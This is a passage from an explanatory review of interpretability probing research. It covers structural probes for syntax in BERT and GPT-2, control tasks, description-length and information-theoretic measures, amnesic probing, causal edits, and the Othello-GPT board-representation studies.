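The gaps add up to 4.1, so the error, counting each pair once, is 4.1/25, or about 0.16. The tree derived from the distances is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. To find it, one links the closest pairs in order, skipping any pair that would close a loop, until every word is connected. Here the procedure picks Birds–near, the–house, near–house and house–sing. The last link is wrong because it attaches "sing" to the nearest noun instead of to its subject. Three of the four links are right, so the undirected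 unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is 75%.

A method that uses no grammar also does fairly well. If we join each word to the next, we get Birds–near and the–house right and score 50%.

The score also depends on the annotation scheme used to draw the tree. Universal Dependencies links both "Birds" and "near" directly to "house". Under this scheme, the same probe output would score 50% and the chain 25%. Hewitt and Manning pointed out that some such conventions are arbitrary. They gave this as one reason to probe for distances, which can be roughly right even where a model differs from the annotators on particular links.

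### How much of the score do the baselines explain?

Hewitt and Manning compared the language models with several systems that should not be able to parse. The correlation in the last column measures how well the probe's distances rank pairs of words by tree distance.

| System | UUAS | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 |
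| Averages of ELMo's word vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| ELMo's word vectors passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

A recurrent layer reads a sentence word by word and mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours. With random weights it still reaches 59.8, which is 72% of BERT-large's 82.5. The chain alone reaches 59%. Most of BERT-large's score therefore does not require a model that has learned syntax, though the remaining 22.7 points might.

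Those points are still a large gain. The untrained layer misses about 40% of the links and BERT-large misses 17.5%, so BERT-large makes less than half as many errors. Hewitt and Manning also found that the untrained layer's trees were mostly simple departures from a chain, whereas BERT's trees often had the right long links. The untrained layer is a good null model for ELMo but a rougher one for BERT, because it was the size of ELMo's layers and received ELMo's trained word vectors. The experiment included no untrained BERT.

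When Hewitt and Manning limited the number of dimensions that the probe's matrix B could produce, accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128, although BERT-large's activations have 1,024. Even a 64-by-1,024 matrix has more than 65,000 adjustable numbers, which is why later researchers wanted control tasks.

The 2019 paper's abstract presents the results as evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly" in the models' geometry. Its discussion more carefully describes the study as a test of one very strict hypothesis about how a network might encode syntax. Hewitt is more careful still in his Stanford NLP blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*. He explains that a probe cannot show whether a model has learned syntax, only whether the model encodes syntax in a form that that probe can extract. He also shows some recovered trees in which "the" is attached to a verb, an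 error no competent parser would make.

### An ordinary parser does better, by one measure

If the UUAS described only BERT, it should not depend much on how the probe is trained. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues tested this in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) by keeping the matrix B and replacing the training objective with a standard one for parsers. The new objective defines the error as the total current distance along the correct tree minus the total along the minimum spanning tree. In the example above, these totals are 4.8 and 4.6, so the error is 0.2. Training reduces it by moving "Birds" and "sing" closer together or "house" and "sing" further apart. The structural probe's objective also penalises the distance of 3.2 between "the" and "sing", which should be 4 but does not affect the tree.

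Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained the structural probe and the parser on the final layer of a multilingual BERT. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 points. The probe scored higher in all nine on the correlation of distances, which Hewitt and Manning had introduced, so each tool did better on the measure its training objective rewards. When the researchers converted both sets of predictions into trees and measured distances along those trees, the average difference in correlation almost vanished.

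A reviewer objected that a parser's training already assumes trees, so a parser cannot show that a network organised words into trees on its own. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe also learns from correct trees, which are given to it as tables of distances between words. The reply seems right, since both tools are fitted to a structure that linguists supplied.

The parser's higher score means that BERT's activations contain more recoverable syntax than the structural probe had found. It also means that a single UUAS can't measure how much syntax a model contains, because changing the probe's objective, without changing BERT or the probe's size, raised the English score by 11 points.

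### Jabberwocky sentences

A probe that finds "Birds" and "sing" close together may have detected a subject and its verb, or it may have detected that birds are the sort of thing that sings. These explanations are hard to separate using ordinary sentences, because words that are related grammatically are usually related in meaning too. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, addressed this problem with sentences modelled on Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which is full of invented words but follows English grammar.

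Hall Maudslay and Cotterell took test sentences with known trees and replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords, which look like English but mean nothing. Each pseudoword took the same grammatical form as the word it replaced, so "Birds near the house sing" might become "Flabs near the gronk sleem". The tree is unchanged, and an English speaker can still tell that "flabs" is the subject of "sleem". The researchers trained the structural probe and the parser-style probe on representations of ordinary sentences from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, then tested both probes on the original and pseudoword versions of the test sentences.

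All three models did worse on the nonsense sentences. With the parser-style probe, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points, though BERT still beat the best comparable baseline, which used only word vectors and positions, by 20.4 points. For the structural probe, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell measured the correlation of distances. Their baseline ignored the words and gave every sentence of the same length the same typical tree. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell by 77%. GPT-2's correlation dropped to 0.580, just below the 0.584 of a left-to-right chain.

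The probes thus rely partly on meaning. But the drop does not measure how much of BERT's syntax is really semantics. The probes were trained on ordinary sentences, so they may have learned to use clues that pseudowords lack and missed others that work with both real words and pseudowords. Pseudowords are also unfamiliar input for the language model itself. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell declined to draw conclusions about BERT because of how the probes were trained. They thought a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense, but they had too few pseudowords to do this.

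They also raised a simpler concern. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible undirected trees, some far more common than others. If the probe also had to give each link a direction and one of 36 labels, there would be just over a billion possibilities. A high UUAS is therefore a much smaller achievement than a full grammatical analysis.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also observed that later papers stated probing results more strongly than the original papers had. One paper credited models such as BERT with "great abilities" to capture syntactic structure, citing Jawahar and colleagues. Another cited Hewitt and Manning for "impressive degrees of syntactic structure". The observation fits the first case better, because "impressive degrees" is hardly stronger than the claim about entire trees in Hewitt and Manning's abstract. The cautious passages were in the discussion section, and readers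 who cite a paper for one sentence are more likely to remember its abstract.

### Which links does the probe find?

An average over thousands of links may hide the interesting failures, so Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) sorted the links by type of difficulty in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*. For BERT-large and two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, they trained structural probes and a variant that also predicts each link's direction and type. They tested the probes on web text and 80,000 sentences generated from templates.

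The distance between words in the sentence affected the probe's accuracy most. Adding adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 percentage points once the two were three positions apart. Depth in the tree also mattered, and for links ten levels down, the probe was no better than the raw activations with no learned map.

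A single noun between the subject and the verb often misled the probe. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", it tended to attach the verb to both the cat and the mouse, and it produced more wrong trees than correct ones. Errors were more frequent when both nouns were singular or both plural, so that the verb's form did not show which noun was its subject. People make a related mistake when they say "the key to the cabinets are lost", but they rarely misunderstand a sentence as short as the one about the mouse. The problem was somewhat less severe for BERT, which has access to the words on both sides, than for the models that process text from left to right.

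Across the web text, the probes still recovered links far more accurately than a chain or the raw activations did. Diego-Simón and colleagues listed several possible causes of the failures. Most links in the training data join neighbouring words, so the probe may be biased toward short links. The models might encode syntax along a curved surface that a linear map distorts, or they might not fully encode these trees. Only the last cause would be a limit in how the models encode syntax, rather than in the probe.

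One of Diego-Simón and colleagues' results seems to conflict with the Jabberwocky test. They found that a word's predictability in context made little difference to probe accuracy, and took this as a sign that probes should work better on nonsense than on long or deep links. But unlike a pseudoword, an unexpected English word still has a meaning and other words it usually appears with, so results for unpredictable words probably can't settle how well probes handle nonsense.

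In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) examined the role of individual words more directly by scoring each of 42 grammatical relations separately in five models, from BERT to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Fixed combinations such as "because of" scored near the top, while links between whole clauses scored near the bottom, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". How often a relation occurred did not explain the difference.

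In BERT, three properties of a relation accounted for about 74% of the variation in its score. Two were the usual distance between the linked words and how much that distance varies. The third was the diversity of the head words, the governing words in each pair, measured so that similar words count as less diverse. Each additional bit of diversity was associated with a score about 8 points lower. A fully abstract representation of "subject of" would not depend on how varied the verbs are, so Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect as a limit on abstraction in language models. The probe may cause part of the effect, because it has to fit one linear map to all 42 relations. The researchers trained only one probe at each point in a model, so the study does not show how stable the individual scores are.

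They also repeated the analysis on one of the RoBERTa models that Sinha and colleagues had trained on shuffled sentences, and the pattern disappeared. So the probe picks up more in normally trained models than knowledge of which words tend to occur together.

### Structure that the probe was not trained to find

A probe trained on linguists' trees might seem bound to return them. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, looked for differences that the training trees do not contain. They wrote sets of three questions:

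- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In all three questions, the training scheme places "him" or "he" one link from "eat" or "ate", so a probe that only reproduced the scheme would give the same distance each time. But compared with the "see" question, the distance was larger in the "expect" question and smaller in the "think" question. This held in most layers of all 13 models tested, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters. Word order explains the larger distance, because "to" comes between the two words. It doesn't explain the smaller one, because the two words are adjacent in both "he ate" and "him eat".

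Chen and Chin link the pattern to phases, which in Noam Chomsky's Minimalist theory are stretches of a sentence that the grammar completes as units. In "he ate", the pronoun and the verb belong to an embedded clause that forms a phase, which should hold them together. In "him to eat", a phase boundary separates the pronoun from the verb, and no embedded phase contains both.

A simpler explanation is that "he" and "ate" are closer because a subject form goes with a past-tense verb. To test this, Chen and Chin copied the activation of one main verb, such as "think", into a question with another, such as "expect", without changing the words. Their theory predicts that this will move "what" and the embedded subject apart and bring the embedded subject and verb closer together, and that the reverse swap will do the opposite. All four shifts occurred in 8 of the 13 models. In the other five, at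 least one shift was missing or went the wrong way, and Chen and Chin cannot explain why those models differ.

The experiment is good evidence that a probe can reveal structure absent from its training labels, but weaker evidence that this structure reflects phases. The "think" question also has a phase boundary between subject and verb, which should move them farther apart, while their shared clause should bring them closer together. Minimalist theory does not specify which effect is stronger. Chen and Chin had to assume that the shared clause has the stronger effect, and they present phases as one possible account. The causal test measured its effects with the probe, so it does not show whether the models' choice of words depends on this structure.

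### Do better trees go with better grammar?

If models rely on the trees that probes recover, one might expect models with more accurate trees to make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared tree accuracy with grammatical performance in 32 models. Manning, one of the paper's four authors, also helped invent the structural probe.

Agarwal and colleagues trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each model and found that the probes' scores did not predict the model's accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar test. BLiMP contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "The girls hurt themselves" and "The girls hurt herself", and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. For the structural probe, a UUAS 10 points higher went with an accuracy only 1.3 points higher, and the relationship was not statistically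 significant (p = 0.117). Differences in UUAS accounted for about 5% of the differences in accuracy.

Of the 13 areas of grammar in BLiMP, only agreement between a pronoun such as "themselves" and its antecedent showed a significant relationship, which Agarwal and colleagues suspect is spurious. They also trained a control probe to recover similarities in word meaning rather than syntax, and its scores significantly predicted how well models handled irregular word forms. With this many comparisons, an occasional significant result is to be expected by chance.

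With only 32 models, a p-value of 0.117 does not rule out a modest relationship. A model might also recover every link that matters for agreement but miss others, and then its overall UUAS would be of little use. Agarwal and colleagues addressed this by checking single links on four especially hard sets of sentences. For agreement, for example, they checked whether the probe had joined the verb to its subject. On three of the four sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses would match.

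This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models use the probe's tree to choose a verb. Models may still use syntactic information in some other form, but Agarwal and colleagues could not test for that because they changed nothing inside the models.

### Changing the parse inside the model

The best evidence that models use syntax comes from experiments that edit their internal representations of it. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, gave BERT sentences with a missing word and two possible syntax trees, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word should be "was" if the woman saw the boy and only the dog was falling, or "were" if she saw that both were falling.

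They changed BERT's activations at one layer in small steps, keeping the probe fixed, until the probe's output was as close as possible to one of the two trees. They then passed the edited activations through BERT's remaining layers and recorded its prediction for the missing word. Unlike amnesic probing, which removes a property from the activations, this method replaces one legitimate reading with another.

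Edits towards the "were" tree raised the probability of plural words, and for most of the middle layers the two trees led to significantly different predictions. The edits also moved BERT's predictions in the right direction on a second set of sentences, which suggests that they had not simply made BERT treat something as plural. In "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", one tree calls for a word like "she" and the other for an adverb like "immediately", so a general shift towards plurals would not help.

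The success depended on probes for tree distance, and probes for a word's depth in the tree had little effect. Non-linear distance probes worked better than the linear kind that Hewitt and Manning had used. In a BERT model trained further to answer questions, no probe had a consistent effect, although probes could recover trees from that model just as well.

An edit may fail even when the model uses syntax. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) suggested that BERT stores syntactic information more than once, so a probe might read and edit one copy while the model uses another. They estimated how much each half of an activation reveals about a word's depth in the syntax tree, and found that the second half alone was nearly as informative as the whole. They therefore trained new probes with a random part of the activation blanked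 out each time, to make them draw on every copy.

Edits with these probes did change the question-answering model's answers. For the sentence "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", for example, editing the tree influenced the model's answer about who had the telescope. Supplying the correct tree also improved the model's performance on a set of difficult questions.

Researchers who look harder after an unwelcome result, as Feynman described physicists doing with the charge of the electron, can produce a false positive. That is less likely here because Tucker and colleagues measured the duplication separately from the edits it was meant to explain, and because their improved method could still fail. It did so on two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, whose predictions never shifted by more than 1%.

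*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-2, which predicts text from left to right and so has to process unfinished sentences. In "Even though the band left the party", the party may be what the band left or the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on". Edits towards one reading made matching continuations more likely in both GPT-2 and its largest version, though Eisape and colleagues call the effects small in absolute terms.

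Only a small non-linear probe, which tracked the steps of a parser as it built the tree word by word, produced the expected changes in predictions. A probe based on the geometry of the structural probe did not, even though the structural probe itself recovered trees from the largest GPT-2 about as well as from BERT-base. Duplicated information is a less likely explanation for the failure this time, because Eisape and colleagues had also blanked out parts of the activations when training the probes they used for editing.

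### What "contains a tree" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model contains a syntax tree if someone can decode the tree from its activations. Hewitt and Manning's finding that this is possible has held up well across many later models and against baselines that use only word order. The decoding recovers most of the tree, but the links it misses tend to be the long and deep ones for which a tree is most useful.

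Linguists usually also expect a syntax tree to be abstract, meaning that a subject relates to its verb in the same way regardless of which words they are or how many words separate them. The trees that probes recover do not fully meet this standard. It is unclear whether the models also fail to meet it, because a probe trained on ordinary sentences can miss an abstract structure or mix it with clues from meaning.

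In the strongest sense, a model contains a syntax tree if it uses the tree to produce its output. Edits to BERT and GPT-2 show that information about the parse can change their predictions for certain ambiguous sentences. The edits do not show that the models use the distances the structural probe measures, and the evidence suggests that GPT-2 does not. These results could also occur without a complete tree. To choose between "sing" and "sings" after "Birds near the house", a model must identify the subject, but it could do that without working out where "the" belongs in the tree.

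## When a probe succeeds or fails, what does that say about the network?

The probes for BERT's pipeline and for syntax trees both started from linguists' labels. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes this approach as standard. A researcher lists the kinds of information that a model might plausibly encode, then tries to extract each one from the activations. A probe can therefore test only for the kinds of information the researcher listed. A high score may reflect what the probe learned from its own training examples, or information that the network carries but never uses. If the score is low, the network may still have the information in a form that the researcher's labels don't match.

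### Control tasks

Suppose a probe labels 97% of words with the right part of speech. It may have read the part of speech from the activation, or it may have identified the word and learned from its training examples that "dog" is usually a noun. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how accurate a probe can be by memorising words.

A control task keeps the sentences and the set of tags but makes the answers arbitrary. Hewitt and Liang drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "dog" drew "adverb", it was an adverb in every sentence. No language model could have learned these tags from text, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

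selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang trained several probes on the first layer of ELMo, including linear and multilayer probes. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the numbers in an activation. A multilayer probe is a small neural network, here with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
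| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large multilayer probe are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but their selectivity (real accuracy minus control accuracy) differs widely: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 for the linear probe and 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 for the multilayer one. The large probe learns an arbitrary list of tags almost as well as it learns English parts of speech, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points and more than tripled its selectivity. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not help on this task.

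The large probe also often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe created this distinction itself by combining two separate clues, that the word is a name and that it looks plural.

Selectivity can change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to words being easier to identify from the first layer, which lets a probe there rely more on memorisation.

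Even high selectivity can't show which part of a network a property comes from. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. But when Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent layer, the linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6. That layer had learned nothing, so the trained word vectors beneath it probably supplied most of the information.

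It also rests on the assumption that accuracy on random tags is due to the probe alone, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. The study's prompting method scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective method compared, although the study's other tests pointed the other way. Activations that make words easy to tell apart will also help with random tags, as Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of layers suggests.

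A control also has to account for the specific shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the result. All 50 main probes beat their controls. The average margins were 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

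### Measuring a probe's effort

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring accuracy and effort together, in bits.

Imagine that Alice has a set of activations with their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as short a message as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label costs −log₂ *p* bits. A label with a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits, whereas a blind guess among 45 tags costs 5.5. But Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the message has to cover that as well:

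description length = cost of the labels given the probe + cost of conveying the probe

Voita and Titov calculated this in two ways. The variational code includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and its training procedure removes units the probe doesn't need. With the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a model, and she and Bob each train the same probe on them. Alice uses that probe to encode the next batch, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until Bob has all the labels. If the activations have a clear pattern, the probe can learn it from a few examples, and the remaining labels take few bits to send.

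The choice of measure made a large difference for ELMo's word vectors, which contain no information about context. A multilayer probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random ones, so judged by accuracy, the vectors seem to encode the random tags better. But under the variational code, the real tags took 163 kilobits and the random tags 267. The probe for the real tags kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, compared with 214 and 137 for the random tags. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

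Description length and selectivity can rank layers differently. Encoding the real tags took 85 kilobits with ELMo's first layer and 103 with its second, which makes the first layer better by description length, but Hewitt and Liang had found the second more selective. Description length includes the benefit of any information that makes the tags easier to predict, including which word is present, whereas selectivity is meant to exclude the benefit of knowing the word. A researcher who asks which layer "represents parts of speech best" has to decide whether to count that benefit.

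### Can activations contain more than the sentence?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the usual question is badly posed. They defined the information that an activation R carries about a label T as the mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. For English parts of speech, H(T) is an estimated 3.61 bits and H(T | R) is an estimated 0.23 bits with multilingual BERT's activations, so the activations supply about 3.38 bits of information about the label.

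Their argument starts from the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that no calculation can add information about a label to its input. BERT calculates its activations from the sentence S, so

I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

Now assume that no two sentences ever produce the same activations. Someone could then, in principle, work back from the activations to the sentence. Working back is also a calculation, so the theorem gives

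I(T; S) ≤ I(T; BERT(S))

Both can hold only if the two sides are equal, so BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. The same is true of any network that gives different sentences different activations, however little it has learned. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that looking for syntax in activations is "nonsensical" under this definition.

They also concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe available, because there is no difference between a probe learning a task and activations encoding it. They considered selectivity a poor guide to choosing a probe because it penalises memorisation, and people memorise words when they learn a language.

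The usual reply is that ease of extraction matters more than the amount of information. An encrypted letter contains everything in the original, but it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. A network's later layers are similarly limited. They take weighted sums and apply simple functions, so they can use a property far more readily if a single weighted sum is enough to extract it.

Pimentel and colleagues accepted that ease of extraction is worth studying and urged researchers to define it precisely. In their own experiments, they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. By the theorem, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as the fixed vectors. Yet the estimates for BERT were lower in six of eleven languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about parts of speech remained with BERT and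 only 0.23 with fastText. A probe trained on limited data is evidently measuring how easy the information is to learn, even when the researcher intends to measure how much is present.

Description length is one attempt to measure how easily a probe can extract information from a network. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, because a researcher can do well on one by neglecting the other. Both proposals still depend on a choice of what counts as a simple probe. "The network encodes X" is therefore shorthand for "this kind of probe can extract X from the network with this much effort".

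### Information that a network does not need

A network may not use information that a probe can easily extract from it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this by training networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless.

Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one group only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They trained a comparison group on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. A probe then predicted the tense of new sentences from each network's activations. For one type of network, it was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, where guessing would give 50%. Results for predicting whether the subject was singular or plural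 were similarly close, at 78.8% and 79.5%.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a related experiment with the full training set, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when the vectors started out random. But past-tense and mixed training again gave nearly equal scores, so the task itself still made little difference.

Ravichander and colleagues got an even clearer result from an artificial task in which networks had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" had nothing to do with the answer, but probes could detect it well above chance. Larger networks retained more of this information than smaller ones.

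These were small networks of an older kind, but *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found the same gap in transformers, the type of network that includes BERT and GPT-2. The models processed nested brackets such as "([ ])". Probes could read how deeply a bracket was nested, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, and which open bracket had to be closed next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking the model's attention to the bracket that had to be closed next made performance collapse. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the interventions were of different kinds. Still, structural probes are designed to detect depth and distance in language models, so the result is a reason for caution about treating their success as evidence that a model uses this information.

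A network can fail to use information that would have given it the right answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a language model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the final layer identified the right value in 73.9% of them, 37 times the rate expected from guessing.

### Removing a property

To find out whether a network uses a property, one can remove the property and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with the 12-layer BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, then removed from the activations the directions that the classifier relied on. They repeated both steps on what was left until a new classifier did hardly better than always choosing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words.

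Any large change to the activations can harm a model, whatever information it removes. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions. If this did as much damage as the targeted removal, they did not count the result as evidence that the model used the targeted information. The table gives their results for BERT's final layer when the input included the word BERT was predicting. Accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

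| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase beginnings | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase endings | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

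Probes could find the beginnings and endings of phrases, but removing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance (0.085, p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase boundaries show that a probe can find a property at a layer where it doesn't matter. BERT may have used the boundaries earlier, since removing them from its middle layers reduced accuracy when the word it had to predict was hidden.

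The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is good. Removing the broad categories lowered accuracy by 28 points more than removing random directions, and accuracy recovered fully when Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct categories and retrained the prediction step. As expected, when the word was hidden, accuracy fell much more on determiners such as "the" (from 82% to 17%) than on nouns (from 43% to 34%). In one sentence, BERT's prediction changed from "a" to "final".

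The case for dependency labels is much weaker, although Elazar and colleagues counted them as important. Removing the label information lowered accuracy by 87 points, but random removal lowered it by 82. Both took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which leaves little information of any kind. When the word was hidden, targeted and random removal both left an accuracy of 4.7%, which by the study's own rule is no evidence that BERT uses the labels.

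Removal can also be incomplete. The method removes only what a linear classifier can read, and later layers can rebuild the property from what remains. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual in the experiments with visible words. A small effect from removal may therefore mean that the network still had the information in another form.

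*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original removal method with two newer ones. In two of three cases, random removal hurt the model more than the original targeted method did. This never happened with the newer methods, which are more precise. This problem doesn't rule out amnesic probing, but conclusions that depend on the original removal method need checking.

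### Othello-GPT and the wrong labels

Ravichander and colleagues suggested that a probe's failure can be more meaningful than its success, and Elazar and colleagues reasoned that a model cannot use information that a probe can't find. Both ideas depend on the researcher having chosen suitable labels. Research on Othello-GPT, a small network trained on moves from the board game Othello, shows what can happen when the labels are unsuitable.

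In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a list of moves does not directly show each disc's current colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on 20 million random games, written as lists of squares, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

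Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%, not much lower than the 26.7% on a randomised network. Multilayer probes reduced the error rate to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the randomised network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

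In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labeled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. Linear probes for the new labels reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black and white reached at most 75.0%. Wattenberg co-wrote both papers.

A simplified example explains the difference. Suppose that one number in the network, *m*, is +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let *t* be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The colour of the disc is then

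colour = *m* × *t*

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A black disc has *m* = +1 on Black's turn and *m* = −1 on White's, and for a white disc it is the other way round. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* can separate the colours, because that requires multiplying them. A multilayer probe can learn to do so. The nonlinearity that Li and colleagues found was therefore in the translation from the network's code to their labels.

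The scores fit this explanation. In Li and colleagues' data, 53% of the squares were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and picked black or white at random for the rest would be right 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time, close to the accuracy of the linear black-and-white probes.

The network's encoding also suits the game, because the rules are the same for both players and a network that tracks "mine" and "yours" needs only one version of them. Nanda and colleagues remarked that this was obvious only in hindsight, and warned against "projecting our preconceptions".

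Li and colleagues had also edited the network's activations so that their probe gave a different colour for one square, and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The average number of wrong predictions per position, judged against the altered board, fell from 2.68 to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10, simply by adding a vector for "mine" or "yours". Their work corrected only the account of how the network represents the colours, and confirmed that the network tracks the board and uses it.

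None of the earlier checks (a randomised network, a more powerful probe and a causal intervention) had shown that the labels were unsuitable. Control tasks would not have helped either, since they check whether a probe succeeded too easily. Someone had to think of a different category and try it. Nanda did so in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, and the core work took about 20 hours using the network that the original team had released.

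*Beyond Decodability* proposes an "encoding probe" that might make such problems easier to notice. It works in the opposite direction, reconstructing activations from the researcher's features. With Othello-GPT, black-and-white labels would probably have left much of the activity unexplained. This would have suggested that something was missing without identifying it.

Even with the right labels, a probe may find information that the network does not use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a one-layer version of Othello-GPT also encodes the board linearly but does not rely on that encoding to choose moves, while a four-layer version does.

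The full network does not always seem to need the board either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often had the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than their probes could read the whole board correctly. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler clues may be enough. But editing the board still changed the predictions late in the game, so they suggested that the network has more than one way of finding a legal move.

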